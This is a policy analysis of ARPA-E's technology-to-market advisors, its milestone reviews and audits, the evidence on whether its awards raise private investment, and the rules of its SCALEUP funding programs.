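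ARPA-E's (2024) schedule for quarterly reviews sets aside most of the meeting for milestones that are due or overdue, so a late market milestone would come up there. Intellectual property and contact with industry come later, followed by wider risks and possible changes of direction. ARPA-E then gives the team its own view of where the milestones stand and suggests how to meet the next ones, according to another set of its slides (ARPA-E, 2023).

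The consequences of missing a market milestone depend on why the team missed it. If three charger makers refused to talk, the team may have picked the wrong market, and the program director could agree to a different one. If nobody on the team called them, the T2M lead isn't doing the job. Neither failure would necessarily end the award, but the program director could count either one against the team at the next go/no-go point.

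Auditors found that ARPA-E had no written rules on how to verify go/no-go milestones, when to end a project, or who could decide to end it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2011). ARPA-E said that it checked the milestones at quarterly reviews. The auditors wanted the procedure in writing because program directors stay only a few years, and a successor might judge the same project differently. By the time of the report, ARPA-E had drafted a policy on ending projects, and the department's lawyers and procurement staff were reviewing it.

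Breaking the terms of an award is more serious than missing a target. A team that fails to report an invention can lose its rights to it. The DOE Office of Inspector General also lists withholding payments, refusing to cover some costs, suspending or ending the award, and cutting the team off from future federal money. These penalties work only if someone notices the problem. The auditors checked 20 awards covering 62 inventions and found that some or all of the yearly reports were missing for six inventions under four of the awards. ARPA-E had not been validating the reports and has since agreed to improve its checks.

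### The money set aside for outreach

ARPA-E meets the 5 percent rule for technology transfer and outreach partly by passing it on to its teams. Each team must spend at least 5 percent of its federal money on these activities unless ARPA-E grants a waiver. For the largest award under the 2023 call, the minimum is about $212,000, or about $71,000 a year over three years, which is probably less than one full-time specialist costs. For the smallest award, it is less than $15,000 in total.

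Teams can use the money to travel to meet customers, suppliers and partners, to attend ARPA-E's summit, to buy market research and to apply for patents. They can also pay staff or consultants to work on the T2M plan, and must show how their budgeted spending supports it. They can't spend it on meals, entertainment or gifts.

The 2011 audit is the main public check on this spending. The required share was 2.5 percent until January 2011, when it rose to 5 percent. The auditors found that ARPA-E had no system to ensure it met the requirement, and had not told teams to spend a fixed share or track their spending. The agency then surveyed its teams, which estimated that they had spent $15.3 million, compared with the $10.4 million required under the 2.5 percent rule. The auditors did not consider the estimates reliable, because ARPA-E had not asked for supporting documents. From April 2011 the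 agency put the 5 percent minimum into its calls for applications and had teams report the spending with each invoice. The 2026 audit covered domestic manufacturing and did not revisit this spending.

The auditors and ARPA-E also disagreed about what counts as outreach. At one small company, the auditors questioned $39,992 of direct costs, including meetings with bankers to raise capital and a fee to appear on a local television program. ARPA-E's contracting officer accepted nearly all of it as technology transfer and disallowed only the meals. The auditors replied that federal rules normally exclude such costs, and that the agency should have justified any exception in writing beforehand. Members of Congress took up the issue, and an opening statement for a hearing, published by the House Science Committee (2012), listed the meetings with bankers and the television fee among things that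 taxpayers should not pay for.

The auditors were right about the paperwork, but the meetings with bankers are hard to object to in principle, since ARPA-E wants every team to find someone to pay for its work after the award. The 2023 call lists meetings with customers, suppliers and partners as allowable and doesn't mention investors, but the list is only a set of examples. The television appearance is harder to defend.

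### Guesswork and safe products

Researchers have good reasons to be skeptical of the technology-to-market plan. A team that hasn't yet made a working device can't know what a factory would charge to produce it in ten years, or what competing devices will cost by then. If the plan is guesswork, the team's time would be better spent in the laboratory.

ARPA-E's answer is that the plan is supposed to change, and teams must update it regularly. Monteiro and colleagues describe teams refining their techno-economic analysis as results come in, and say that order-of-magnitude estimates are often good enough early on. This answer is convincing for costs. In the wafer example, the team doesn't need an accurate price to learn that a 50 percent yield is too low and that yield matters more than the price of a wafer. The answer is less convincing for demand, which can change for reasons unrelated to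 the technology.

One risk of constant revision is that a team could rewrite its plan every time it fell short. ARPA-E tries to prevent this by requiring teams to get its approval to change milestones. The National Academies found that the agency rigorously documented and tracked these changes in SWITCHES and canceled two of the 14 projects within two years.

Having to name a first customer may also push teams toward safe products. ARPA-E guards against this mainly by having program directors set the technical targets before any team writes a plan. The 2023 call favored "technically aggressive submissions" with a realistic plan to meet the targets. SWITCHES also judged a device by its potential cost in volume production, which left room for materials that were still very expensive. Two of its projects worked on diamond, which was much further from the market than silicon carbide.

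The protection is only partial. SWITCHES tied its target to the price of silicon, which gave teams a reason to aim at replacing existing switches, the only ones with a price to beat. The National Academies committee thought the most important uses of better switches might be in systems nobody had yet designed. Those systems have no customers to interview, so a team can't put them in its T2M plan.

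## Whether the advisors make a difference

The main studies of ARPA-E look at what happens to teams that win its awards. Those teams get money, a program director's supervision and a T2M advisor, and ARPA-E chose them because it thought they were promising, so any of these could be the reason if they go on to do well.

Public statements tend not to separate the advisors' effect from other reasons for ARPA-E's success. The Association of American Universities (AAU), for example, attributes that success to ARPA-E's program managers, reviews, active management and commercialization goals all at once. The claim that ARPA-E's advisors help its projects is separate from the claims that it picks good projects and that its money helps them.

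In an invented example, 40 of every 100 teams that ARPA-E funds later raise private money, compared with 20 of every 100 it turns down. If ARPA-E chose well, and 30 of the 100 funded teams would have raised money without an award, then selection accounts for 10 teams of the 20-team gap and the award accounts for the other 10. Some of those 10 may have needed the cash, and others the program director's changes to their research, the advisor's introductions, or the reputation that comes with a federal award. Every ARPA-E project has an advisor, so comparing funded teams with rejected ones can't show how many of the 10 raised money because of the advice.

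Congress can decide whether to keep ARPA-E without knowing whether the advisors make a difference, but the question matters to anyone who wants to copy them without the rest of the agency, as a funder of AI safety research might.

### What the 2017 committee could measure

The National Academies' 2017 assessment, paid for by the Department of Energy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, was explicitly required to examine ARPA-E's help with financial, business and marketing skills. In planning its methods, the committee rightly asked whether teams that get more of this help have different results from teams that get little.

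The National Academies committee couldn't answer the question statistically. The T2M program dated only from about 2011, and the committee thought that 13 staff and a few former staff were too small a sample. The small number of advisors is a good reason not to compare them with one another, but it matters less for comparing teams that got a lot of advice with teams that got little, because ARPA-E had 234 completed projects by then. That comparison would have required knowing how much help each team received.

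The committee relied on conversations instead. It formally consulted 15 people, mostly Energy Department officials and national laboratory scientists. Several had been ARPA-E program directors, but none is listed as a T2M advisor. The committee also studied ten individual projects, one whole program and a group of 63 energy storage projects, and its members talked to teams at ARPA-E's events.

Small, young companies, especially those that grew out of university research, told the committee that T2M seemed to work well. Companies that already had marketing and commercialization experience said it added little. These are the opinions of a few teams, and a team can like its advisor without raising more money as a result. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a professor's new company may not know any buyers, while an established manufacturer already has a sales department. The unenthusiastic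 answers may also be more reliable, since a company that hopes for another award has a reason to be polite about the agency's help.

The committee recommended that ARPA-E rethink the program to allow for these differences. It suggested making full T2M plans optional, encouraging academics to write them, and asking other teams only to describe possible products. It also warned against expanding the program too far. ARPA-E does not seem to have fully followed these suggestions, since its 2023 call for grid switches still required a plan from most teams.

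### How ARPA-E picks projects

The 2017 committee had much better data on selection. Its consultants analyzed 2,335 full applications and the reviewers' scores for 1,800 of them. An extra point on the five-point scale raised an application's chance of selection by only 20 percent. If ARPA-E had funded the highest-scoring applications until the money ran out, 49 percent of the projects it chose would not have been funded. Among proposals with the same average score, program directors also tended to prefer those the reviewers disagreed about more.

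The committee found no sign that projects chosen against the reviewers' scores did worse than the others. But it had too few completed projects for a proper statistical test, and even if those projects did no worse, that wouldn't show that program directors choose better than reviewers.

Program directors' freedom to choose teams also makes ARPA-E hard to evaluate. When a funder ranks its applicants and pays for everyone above a cutoff, researchers can compare teams just above and just below the cutoff, which should be nearly identical apart from the award. ARPA-E has no cutoff, and its program directors may choose a team because of something they saw on a laboratory visit, which won't appear in any dataset.

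A consultant for the National Academies committee compared ARPA-E's awards with awards from two other Energy Department offices to see whether ARPA-E's money did more than other federal money. She counted papers and patents and adjusted for each award's size, length, year and type of recipient. The committee concluded that ARPA-E was making progress toward its goals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice either, because the offices choose different types of research and manage it differently.

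The committee had only totals for private investment. ARPA-E announced in 2016 that 45 of its projects had raised more than $1.25 billion from the private sector and that 36 had led to new companies. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that money the projects would have raised anyway.

### The startups of 2010

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) did have comparison groups. It followed 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010. Anna Goldstein, the lead researcher, was also the consultant who compared the awards for the 2017 committee, so the two studies are not fully independent.

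The dataset covered 1,287 US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010. Besides ARPA-E's 25, it included startups that ARPA-E had turned down in 2010 and startups with awards from the department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE). Most of the companies belonged to none of these groups. The researchers adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. They then repeated the analysis on 238 companies that matched closely on these points, including 23 of the ARPA-E startups.

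Between 2011 and 2014, ARPA-E's startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a likely range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the rejected applicants nor EERE's startups had such a lead.

The results for business success were less clear. After 2010, 52 percent of ARPA-E's startups raised venture capital, compared with 40 percent of the other clean-technology companies, but this gap was within the margin of error after the researchers adjusted for the companies' histories. They also found no clear difference in how many companies survived until 2019, went public or were acquired.

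With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. In the matched set, the best estimate was that ARPA-E's startups raised 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, but the likely range ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times.

ARPA-E's startups did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as similar companies. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that companies applying to ARPA-E may have riskier or more expensive plans than most, and that an award may help the winners catch up. But ARPA-E may also have picked the companies that were going to do better anyway, and the researchers write that they can't tell these explanations apart. The press release from UMass Amherst, Goldstein's university, still presented the study as evidence that ARPA-E's funding "accelerated innovation".

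The choice of rejected applicants may also have widened the gap. The researchers found them on a public list of "encouraged" applicants, which ARPA-E published to help unfunded teams make connections. The list covered only 18 percent of the applications rejected that year. Because ARPA-E had encouraged these applicants, they were probably stronger than most rejected applicants. But a company that had already found another investor would have had less reason to join the list, so some of the companies on it may have been the ones having the most trouble raising money.

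### Money without ARPA-E's advice

The study comes closest to separating the effect of ARPA-E's help from that of its money when it compares ARPA-E's startups with EERE's, which also had federal awards. According to Goldstein and colleagues, when ARPA-E began, it differed from EERE in offering commercialization assistance and active management by technical experts.

If advisors help teams find investors, ARPA-E's startups should have raised more money than EERE's, but the study found no clear difference. In the matched set, ARPA-E's startups raised about 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, and EERE's raised about 1.8 times as much. ARPA-E's startups were ahead only on patents, which could be due to its program directors as easily as its advisors. ARPA-E celebrates patents, and the researchers suggest that its staff may have increased them just by encouraging teams to file.

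This is weak evidence that the advisors failed. The EERE estimate is unstable, and in the full dataset it drops to about half the level of other companies. The two offices also backed different industries. Nine of ARPA-E's 25 startups worked on batteries or other energy storage and one on solar power, while EERE funded eight solar companies.

A more serious problem is that these companies won their awards in 2010, about a year before ARPA-E created the T2M program. They had some commercial help, but not from an established group of advisors with T2M plans and contacts built up over several years. The study is therefore very weak evidence about the advisors ARPA-E has now.

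### The 2026 evaluation

Congress asked for another evaluation in the Energy Act of 2020, and the National Academies published it in August 2026. Lowry reports that companies with ARPA-E awards later had more patents and more follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants. Grist describes the winners as "much more likely" to get both. Neither gives the size of the difference.

Among the 2010 startups, 56 percent of ARPA-E's winners already had venture capital when the agency chose them, compared with 18 percent of the rejected applicants. Investors often put more money into companies they have already backed, so some of the winners' later funding would have come without ARPA-E. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but no researcher can adjust for everything a program director noticed.

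According to Hiar, the evaluation also found that ARPA-E's projects led to at least 173 companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors. *ARPA-E: Energy Technology Bets That Matter* (Cody and Maxik 2026), a paper for the advocacy group C3 Solutions, uses the agency's own figures to report that 293 of more than 1,750 projects have attracted nearly $20 billion in private follow-on funding. That is about 17 percent of projects, though some of the others are still running or have only recently ended.

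The 2026 committee also looked for effects beyond the companies that won awards. It measured "field crowding", or how much later patents cluster around the technologies that ARPA-E's teams worked on. Cody and Maxik report significant crowding after about 40 percent of awards and no significant change after just over half. Grist describes crowding as other companies jumping in once a startup has proved that a technology is feasible. That explanation may be right, but patent counts alone can't confirm it, because ARPA-E looks for neglected areas that are ready for progress, and a good program director will sometimes choose a field just before other companies would have entered it anyway. Cody and Maxik also caution that it is hard to separate ARPA-E's effect from wider trends in markets and technology.

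The advisors were less prominent in this evaluation's instructions than in the first's. The statement of task on the National Academies project page covers hiring, active management, SCALEUP and any changes that ARPA-E made after the 2017 review, but doesn't mention T2M advisors or business help by name. Some advisors did speak to the committee, and its chair, Gary Marchant, said that ARPA-E's "unique organization and operations are central to its success", which doesn't separate the advisors from the rest of the agency's work.

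### Who paid for it, and two conflicts of interest

The Department of Energy sponsored the 2026 evaluation with money from ARPA-E, the agency under review. This arrangement is common when Congress orders a review.

The National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. Héctor Abruña was a senior technical partner at GVP Climate, a firm that invests in early-stage clean energy technologies, some of which have received ARPA-E funding. His laboratory's research had led to three startups in fields that ARPA-E funds. Karma Sawyer ran a division at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where she oversaw employees with current ARPA-E awards, and she had once worked at ARPA-E. The National Academies normally bar people with relevant conflicts from their committees, but they made an exception for both members, saying they could find nobody with equivalent experience and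 no conflict.

Neither conflict is likely to have affected a count of patents. The conflicts matter more for the committee's judgments and advice, such as its call for Congress to triple SCALEUP's budget. Both members had the kind of experience a committee needs to judge ARPA-E well, so conflicts like these are hard to avoid in such a small field.

### Why the results on private investment differ

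As the table shows, different comparison groups mostly explain why the 2020 study seems to show that ARPA-E's awards did little for private investment, while the 2026 evaluation seems to show that they did a lot.

| Study | Compared ARPA-E's awardees with | Private money covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies (2017) | Nobody | Funding announced by 2016 | More than $1.25 billion for 45 projects |
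| Goldstein and colleagues | Similar clean-technology startups | Venture capital, 2011–2017 | No clear difference |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Rejected applicants | Venture capital, 2011–2017 | Awardees well ahead |
| National Academies (2026) | Rejected applicants | Follow-on funding in the years after an award | Awardees ahead |

Like the 2026 committee, Goldstein and colleagues found that ARPA-E's startups did better than rejected applicants. The difference disappeared only when they compared the startups with other clean-technology companies instead.

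Neither comparison group is ideal. The rejected applicants wanted to do the same sort of risky work, but ARPA-E had judged them weaker, so comparing the awardees with them makes the awardees look better. The other companies had not been rejected, but many of them were probably doing safer things. ARPA-E funds work that industry tends to avoid, so matching companies that investors already liked would be a considerable achievement for its startups. Investment firms told the US Government Accountability Office, which Goldstein and colleagues cite, that they generally don't fund projects that depend on unproven technologies.

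The 2010 startups were also looking for money at a bad time, because venture capital for clean technology rose quickly from 2006 to 2008 and then fell sharply. *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, a working paper on that boom and bust, describes investors later returning to green businesses. Newer ARPA-E companies could therefore raise more than the 2010 ones even if ARPA-E's help had not improved. Comparing awardees with applicants rejected in the same year removes much of this problem.

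The studies also measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues counted venture capital raised by a few startups, while the 2026 totals cover a much larger group and more types of investor. Kennedy, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied a larger group still, more than 2,900 US startups founded between 2005 and 2020, according to Latitude Media. Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Austria, reports that they found no significant association between public grants and whether climate and energy startups went out of business, were sold or listed on a stock market. But the study combined national and subnational grants of many types, so its average could hide the effect of a good program.

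### Evidence closer to the advisors

Kennedy and colleagues found that startups with public funding had exits at a 155 percent higher rate if they also had corporate investment, and at a 78 percent higher rate if they had other private investment. This suggests that an advisor's introductions to companies could be valuable, but it doesn't show that they are, because companies invest in startups they already expect to succeed.

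*Collaboration Between Start-Ups and Federal Agencies* (Surana, Doblinger and Diaz Anadon, 2020) looks at non-cash help. It found that climate-technology startups gained more patents and follow-on financing from working with government partners than from comparable work with companies or universities. Earlier research on such partnerships covered joint development and licensing, which is closer to sharing a laboratory than to advising on customers. Agencies also choose their partners, so the selection problem applies here too.

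ARPA-E's first teams began their awards before the T2M program existed, and later teams had it from the start. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the program's effect, because other changes at about the same time could also explain better results after 2011. ARPA-E began to enforce its minimum for spending on outreach that year, the venture capital market was recovering from its collapse, and the stimulus money that had paid for the first awards was gone.

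A study of staff turnover would be more convincing. The 2017 committee's consultants studied turnover among program directors, who change often enough to allow a comparison. The consultants found no link between a change of director and whether a project ended early or finished with a good or bad rating. Projects that changed directors were more likely to file a patent application.

Advisors also leave, many of them probably for reasons unrelated to any one project. Researchers could therefore compare teams whose advisor left halfway through the award with teams that kept the same advisor, and see which raised more money afterward. A small difference would be hard to interpret, since a replacement might be just as good. But if teams that went several months without an advisor did clearly worse, that would be evidence that advice matters. The study would require no changes at ARPA-E, as long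 as the agency has kept records of who advised each project and when. Its quarterly technology-to-market ratings would be a poor measure of the results, because the advisor may have influenced them.

### A test that could settle it

The best test would be for ARPA-E to give extra advice to a randomly chosen half of the teams, for example 24 days of an advisor's time each year instead of 12. Every team would keep its advisor, T2M plan and quarterly reviews. Selection and money would be the same for both groups, so any consistent difference in later funding would be due to the extra advice.

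ARPA-E should hire more advisors for the trial. Otherwise the extra advisor days would come out of other teams' time, and the trial would partly measure the harm of taking help away. Salaries and benefits average about $224,000 per post in the 2026 budget, so five more advisors would cost about $1.1 million a year, less than half the average award. The agency could also randomize university spinoffs and experienced companies separately, to check what the two groups told the 2017 committee.

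The difficulty is that the trial would need a lot of projects. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

projects per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the share of teams that would find private follow-on funding with ordinary advice, and q is the share with extra advice. The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one that isn't there. If extra advice raised the share from 17 percent, the current figure for ARPA-E's projects, to 25 percent, the trial would need about 800 projects, 400 in each group. The 2026 budget pays for roughly 124 new projects a year, so starting them all would take more than six years. The 2027 budget request would fund roughly 64 a year, and starting them all would then take more than twelve years. ARPA-E would also have to wait for the last awards to end and for investors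 to decide whether to fund the teams.

A larger effect would be much easier to find. If extra advice doubled the share to 34 percent, 200 projects in total would be enough, which is less than two years of awards at the 2026 level. ARPA-E could also measure something more common than private funding, such as whether a customer had agreed to test the device by the end of the award. If half of the teams normally did this and extra advice raised the share to 65 percent, the trial would need about 170 projects in each group. The result would come sooner, but a customer who tests a device may never buy one.

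Advisors' time is already scarce, and the lottery would only hand out extra days that no team has now, so it wouldn't take help away from any team. Program directors might still object that help should go to the teams that need it most. This is a limit of the trial, because part of a good advisor's value may be knowing which team to focus on in a difficult month. Days assigned by lottery would miss some of that value, so the trial could underestimate what advisors do.

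ARPA-E may not need proof on this scale to justify its advisors. Fifteen advisors at the average cost per post would total about $3.4 million a year, or 1 percent of the agency's 2026 budget. Leaving aside the time teams spend on their T2M plans, the advisors would pay for themselves if they made ARPA-E's projects just over 1 percent more valuable. No trial the agency could run would detect a gain that small. A funder that planned to spend much of its budget on advisors would need a much bigger effect, and nobody has yet shown an effect that large at ARPA-E.

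## How a SCALEUP award works

A SCALEUP award gives a company $5 million to $20 million to find out whether it can make an ARPA-E-funded invention in quantity, at a cost customers would accept, and keep it working reliably. ARPA-E issued the first call in 2019, about eight years after it started the T2M program. Some teams were still finishing their awards with what the agency calls stranded technologies, which worked but had nobody to fund the next stage.

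ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential 2023* (2023), which sets out the rules for that year's round, says that the agency's experience and the views of investors and companies pointed to the same gap. Before anyone would pay for a factory, the technology had to meet its cost and performance targets in practice as well as in a laboratory. A T2M advisor can find an investor and learn which figures that investor wants, but someone still has to build the equipment and run it long enough to produce them.

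ARPA-E also argued that stranding helps foreign competitors, who "can and do capture" inventions that American taxpayers paid for and develop them overseas. It gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how often this happens, and some stranded inventions may have no takers anywhere.

### What the money pays for

A SCALEUP project turns a laboratory result into a product that a company could manufacture in volume, connects the product to the larger system it will be part of, and collects performance data over a longer period. It also tests whether the product is practical to manufacture and reliable in use.

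The invented membrane team from earlier might finish its ordinary award with hand-sized sheets that last six years and match the $50 yearly cost of the membrane factories use now. In a SCALEUP project, a company could coat the membrane onto long rolls with a production machine and run it on real factory gas for a year. If 30 percent of each roll were faulty and the original estimate had assumed no waste, a good square meter would cost about $429 instead of $300, or $71 per year, and the membrane would no longer be competitive. The company would know to fix the coating process before anyone paid for a factory.

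ARPA-E calls this scale-up and "pre-pilot" work, meaning it comes before a full pilot plant. Applicants in 2023 needed an early prototype that worked under controlled conditions. The agency could reject projects that still had to prove their basic idea or that would only raise the output of an existing pilot line or factory. *DOE to award $100 million in grants amid science funding cuts* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the current program targets technology readiness levels 7 or 8. This sounds too high for pre-pilot work, because a level 8 technology is a finished system that has passed its tests.

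SCALEUP differs from an ordinary ARPA-E award mainly in who chooses the theme and technical targets. An ordinary program sets both in advance, as in ARPA-E's *Stimulate Utilization of Plentiful Energy in Rocks through High-Temperature Original Technologies (SUPERHOT)*, a 2025 call for geothermal technologies. SCALEUP covers every type of energy technology, and applicants propose their own targets and explain how meeting them would persuade others to pay for the next stage. Award size is a less reliable way to tell the two apart, because a large ordinary award can be bigger than a small SCALEUP award. For example, an ordinary call in May 2024 offered awards of $250,000 to $10 million (ARPA-E, 2024).

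An extension gives an existing team more time or money to continue its project. SCALEUP is a new competition, so another company can win instead of the original team. ARPA-E can renew a SCALEUP award if Congress has provided the money and the project has made substantial progress.

SCALEUP awards are generally too small to pay for a demonstration plant, which is a full-size or nearly full-size facility that shows a complete process working under commercial conditions. Natron's planned battery factory, for example, would have cost 70 times as much as the largest SCALEUP award.

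A company doesn't have to repay a SCALEUP award, and ARPA-E takes no shares in return. That suits a company that doesn't yet know what its product will cost to make. Such a company would be a poor candidate for a federal loan, which can pay for a large plant but has to be repaid, so the lender needs good reason to expect sales.

### Who could apply in 2023

Every project in the 2023 round had to build on a subject invention from an earlier ARPA-E award, with an exception for some software. The inventor had to report the invention to the government before the first application deadline. Applicants could combine several inventions in one project if the final product needed all of them.

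A company that hadn't made the invention could qualify by buying or licensing the rights from the original team. ARPA-E could inspect the license and reject an applicant that failed to prove it had the rights it needed.

Universities and national laboratories could join a project but couldn't lead one. ARPA-E wanted a business in charge because a business would have the incentive and the skills to raise private money afterward. If a university owned the membrane patent, its technology-transfer office would have to license the invention to a manufacturer or a startup, which could then apply and include the professor's laboratory. An ownership dispute between the original partners could keep a later company out of SCALEUP, which is one reason to settle ownership during the first award.

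Despite ARPA-E's concern about foreign competitors, foreign companies could apply if they had a US subsidiary or affiliate to receive the money, and ARPA-E could waive this condition. But it would not make an award if a company's links to China or another "country of concern" created a security risk, a conflict of interest or certain other problems.

### Commercial partners and cost share

Applicants had to name at least one commercialization partner, such as a future customer, a supplier, a manufacturer or a distributor. A company applying alone had to act as its own partner. ARPA-E preferred at least one partner who could speak for the target customer and expected partners to take part in the project. For example, a factory owner might let the membrane company test its rolls on site.

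At least one partner had to sign a letter of intent describing its role and any limits on it. The letter is stronger evidence of demand than a customer interview, because the partner has agreed to do something, but much weaker than an order, because the partner doesn't promise to buy the product. An energy company with a SCALEUP award therefore lacks the likely buyer that many DARPA projects have.

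Applicants could also bring in a financial partner, such as a venture capital firm, to pay some or all of their cost share. This was optional but counted in their favor.

The cost share was at least 33.3 percent of the project's total cost, or 20 percent for small businesses. The lower rate also applied to teams led by a small business if small businesses did at least 80 percent of the work. Companies could contribute cash or resources such as staff time and use of equipment.

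ARPA-E let companies put off paying their share until the project had spent a third of its budget, which ARPA-E expected to take about a year, but they still owed the full share by the end. For example, if a small business has a $15 million project and ARPA-E pays $12 million of it, the company pays nothing toward the first $5 million. It then has to cover $3 million of the remaining $10 million, or 30 cents of every dollar if it spreads the payments evenly. For a company with a 33.3 percent share, that would be 50 cents.

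The delay gives a company a year of results to show investors before it needs their money. The risk is that if a small business's project ended after it had spent $5 million, the business would owe 20 percent of that, or $1 million, just after its technology had disappointed potential lenders.

### The application process

ARPA-E planned to spend about $100 million on the 2023 round and make five to eight awards, each lasting about three years. The table shows the schedule after ARPA-E adjusted it in November 2023.

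| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| ARPA-E publishes the rules | June 8, 2023 |
| Concept papers due | July 21, 2023 |
| Full applications due | December 13, 2023 |
| Replies to reviewers due | January 16, 2024 |
| Finalists' presentations | February–March 2024 |
| Expected selection | April or May 2024 |
| Expected start of awards | August 2024 |

The concept paper was a summary of up to four pages, plus references. After receiving it, ARPA-E either encouraged or discouraged a full application. Discouragement was meant to save applicants unnecessary work, but they could still apply. Encouraged applicants had about 45 days to prepare their full applications.

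The full application included a 20-page description of the project, a six-minute video, a detailed budget and the letters of intent. Applicants also filled in a spreadsheet showing how the original project had done against its goals, how much money the technology had raised since, and what they had sold. They had to project the company's finances both with and without the award, which gave ARPA-E some idea of the award's additionality (the difference it would make), although applicants had an incentive to understate how well they would do without it.

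Outside experts and ARPA-E staff reviewed the applications, and applicants could answer the reviewers' comments with two pages of text and one page of images. ARPA-E then invited each finalist to a session of up to three hours. The finalist presented its plan for an hour. After a break, ARPA-E interviewed up to three of the finalist's partners for 45 minutes in total, then questioned the finalist for another 45 minutes.

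The partner interviews let ARPA-E test a letter of intent by asking the partner what it would actually do. But the project's lead researcher had to attend, so a partner with doubts about the product might not have mentioned them.

The first SCALEUP call included more coaching. Semi-finalists had a "bootcamp" webinar and a series of online workshops after ARPA-E canceled a planned in-person workshop, according to *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP)*, the University of Akron's copy of the notice for applicants.

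Under the 2023 schedule, awards were expected to start about 14 months after ARPA-E published the rules. That is a long wait for a startup that has used up its first award, and ARPA-E would not reimburse anything an applicant spent before selection. But SCALEUP isn't unusually slow for the agency. For ARPA-E's SUPERHOT program, concept papers were due in February 2025 and full applications in March 2026.

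### How ARPA-E chose the winners

ARPA-E scored applications on technical merit, commercial viability and the team, giving each equal weight. Technical merit covered whether the technology was ready to scale, what had happened to it since the first award, and whether its techno-economic analysis dealt with the main costs. For commercial viability, the agency wanted evidence that customers preferred the product to what they already had, a business model the applicant had tested on them, and a plan for risks such as regulation. It also considered how much the product would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The team's score depended partly on its record of bringing new technologies to market and on how committed its partners were.

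Two-thirds of the assessment therefore depended on the business and the people, so a company with an excellent device but no experienced managers could lose to one with a more modest device and a better plan for selling it.

ARPA-E could also consider other factors, including the balance of its portfolio, whether the project was unlikely to find money elsewhere, and whether the applicant offered to pay more than the minimum cost share.

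The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $100 Million to Support Cutting-Edge Clean Energy Technologies* describes the winners as companies that will show a viable route to commercial use and an ability to attract private investment. A company that could easily attract investment now doesn't need the award, while one that never could would waste it. ARPA-E is looking for companies between the two, which investors would back after another year or two of data. The commercial partners and the cost share help identify these companies, because outsiders have to commit their own resources. But a company with a generous financial partner may score well on commitment because it could have raised the money without the award.

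### SCALEUP Ready

ARPA-E launched the current version of the program, SCALEUP Ready, in October 2024. Awards are still between $5 million and $20 million, and companies still get about a year before they have to start paying their cost share. The biggest change is that companies can apply as soon as they are ready instead of waiting for a new round. Previously, a company that finished its prototype in 2022 would have had to wait for the June 2023 call.

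The call still appears to be open. The official listing, ARPA-E's *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, was last updated in May 2026 and gives a closing date of September 29, 2029. ARPA-E could close applications earlier, since they are open "continuously until otherwise amended".

The program's funding is less certain than its closing date. Rock-Torcivia reports that it had $50 million for each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and that two companies won a combined $40 million in 2026. A $50 million budget pays for two to ten awards a year at $5 million to $20 million each. The $50 million was about 16 percent of ARPA-E's project funds in 2026. If the agency kept SCALEUP at $50 million under the White House's budget request for 2027, the share would rise to about 31 percent, leaving much less for new research.

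ARPA-E has also changed who can apply. According to *Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy Technologies with Untapped Potential (SCALEUP) Ready*, a copy of the program description on the funding website Empower Innovation, companies can no longer apply alone, and every invention must have a patent or at least a US patent application by the time the full application is submitted. The description gives an exclusive license as an example of how another company can qualify, whereas the 2023 rules mentioned only licenses. An exclusive license is worth more to investors because no competitor can get the same one, but a university gives up more by granting it.

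Rock-Torcivia reports that applicants can now ask to talk to a T2M advisor before applying. For the 2023 call, ARPA-E banned staff from discussing the call with applicants from the day it published the call until it announced the winners, and answered written questions through a contracting officer. The change should especially help small companies, which may not know whether their project is at the right stage.

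ARPA-E has also shifted the program's emphasis to industrial resilience and domestic supply chains, including mining and the power grid. Rock-Torcivia says SCALEUP Ready escaped the Trump administration's January 2025 pause on green subsidies because the government classes it as industrial infrastructure and national security.

### Software without a patent

The patent rule disadvantages software most. For example, a company might use an ARPA-E award to write a program that helps grid operators decide which power plants to run. It might describe the program in its reports to the agency but never apply for a patent, because it prefers to keep the code secret.

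The company could have applied in 2023. ARPA-E accepted software without a reported subject invention if a team had developed and reported it under an ARPA-E award and it was for use in manufacturing, inside manufactured products, or on energy infrastructure or systems. The grid program fits the last of these uses. The company would have entered the program's title where other applicants entered an invention number. It would still have needed a commercial partner, perhaps a utility willing to run the program alongside its existing system.

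The same company seems to be ineligible under SCALEUP Ready. Empower Innovation's copy of the description requires both a subject invention and a patent filing, and mentions no exception for software. The company could try to qualify by reporting the method behind its program as an invention and filing a provisional patent application, a cheap first filing that ARPA-E accepts and the patent office doesn't examine. This works only if the method is a real invention that the team made under its award. If the company has been selling the program for more than a year, it could also be too late, since US law generally bars patents after that. The company should ask ARPA-E whether the full rules contain an exception before spending money on lawyers.

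There is a reasonable case for the patent requirement, since a patent gives investors something to own and gives the Energy Department an invention to which it can attach conditions. These reasons apply less well to software, which companies often protect by copyright or secrecy. A strict patent rule could exclude a useful program already running on a utility's computers while admitting a device that has never left the laboratory.

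### The US manufacturing requirement

ARPA-E's manufacturing condition also applies to ordinary awards, but it matters more for SCALEUP because these companies are closer to choosing a factory. Winners in 2023 had to accept it for both their new inventions and the earlier ones they were building on. The Energy Department had widened the requirement in 2021, so a company might take on stricter terms than those in its original award.

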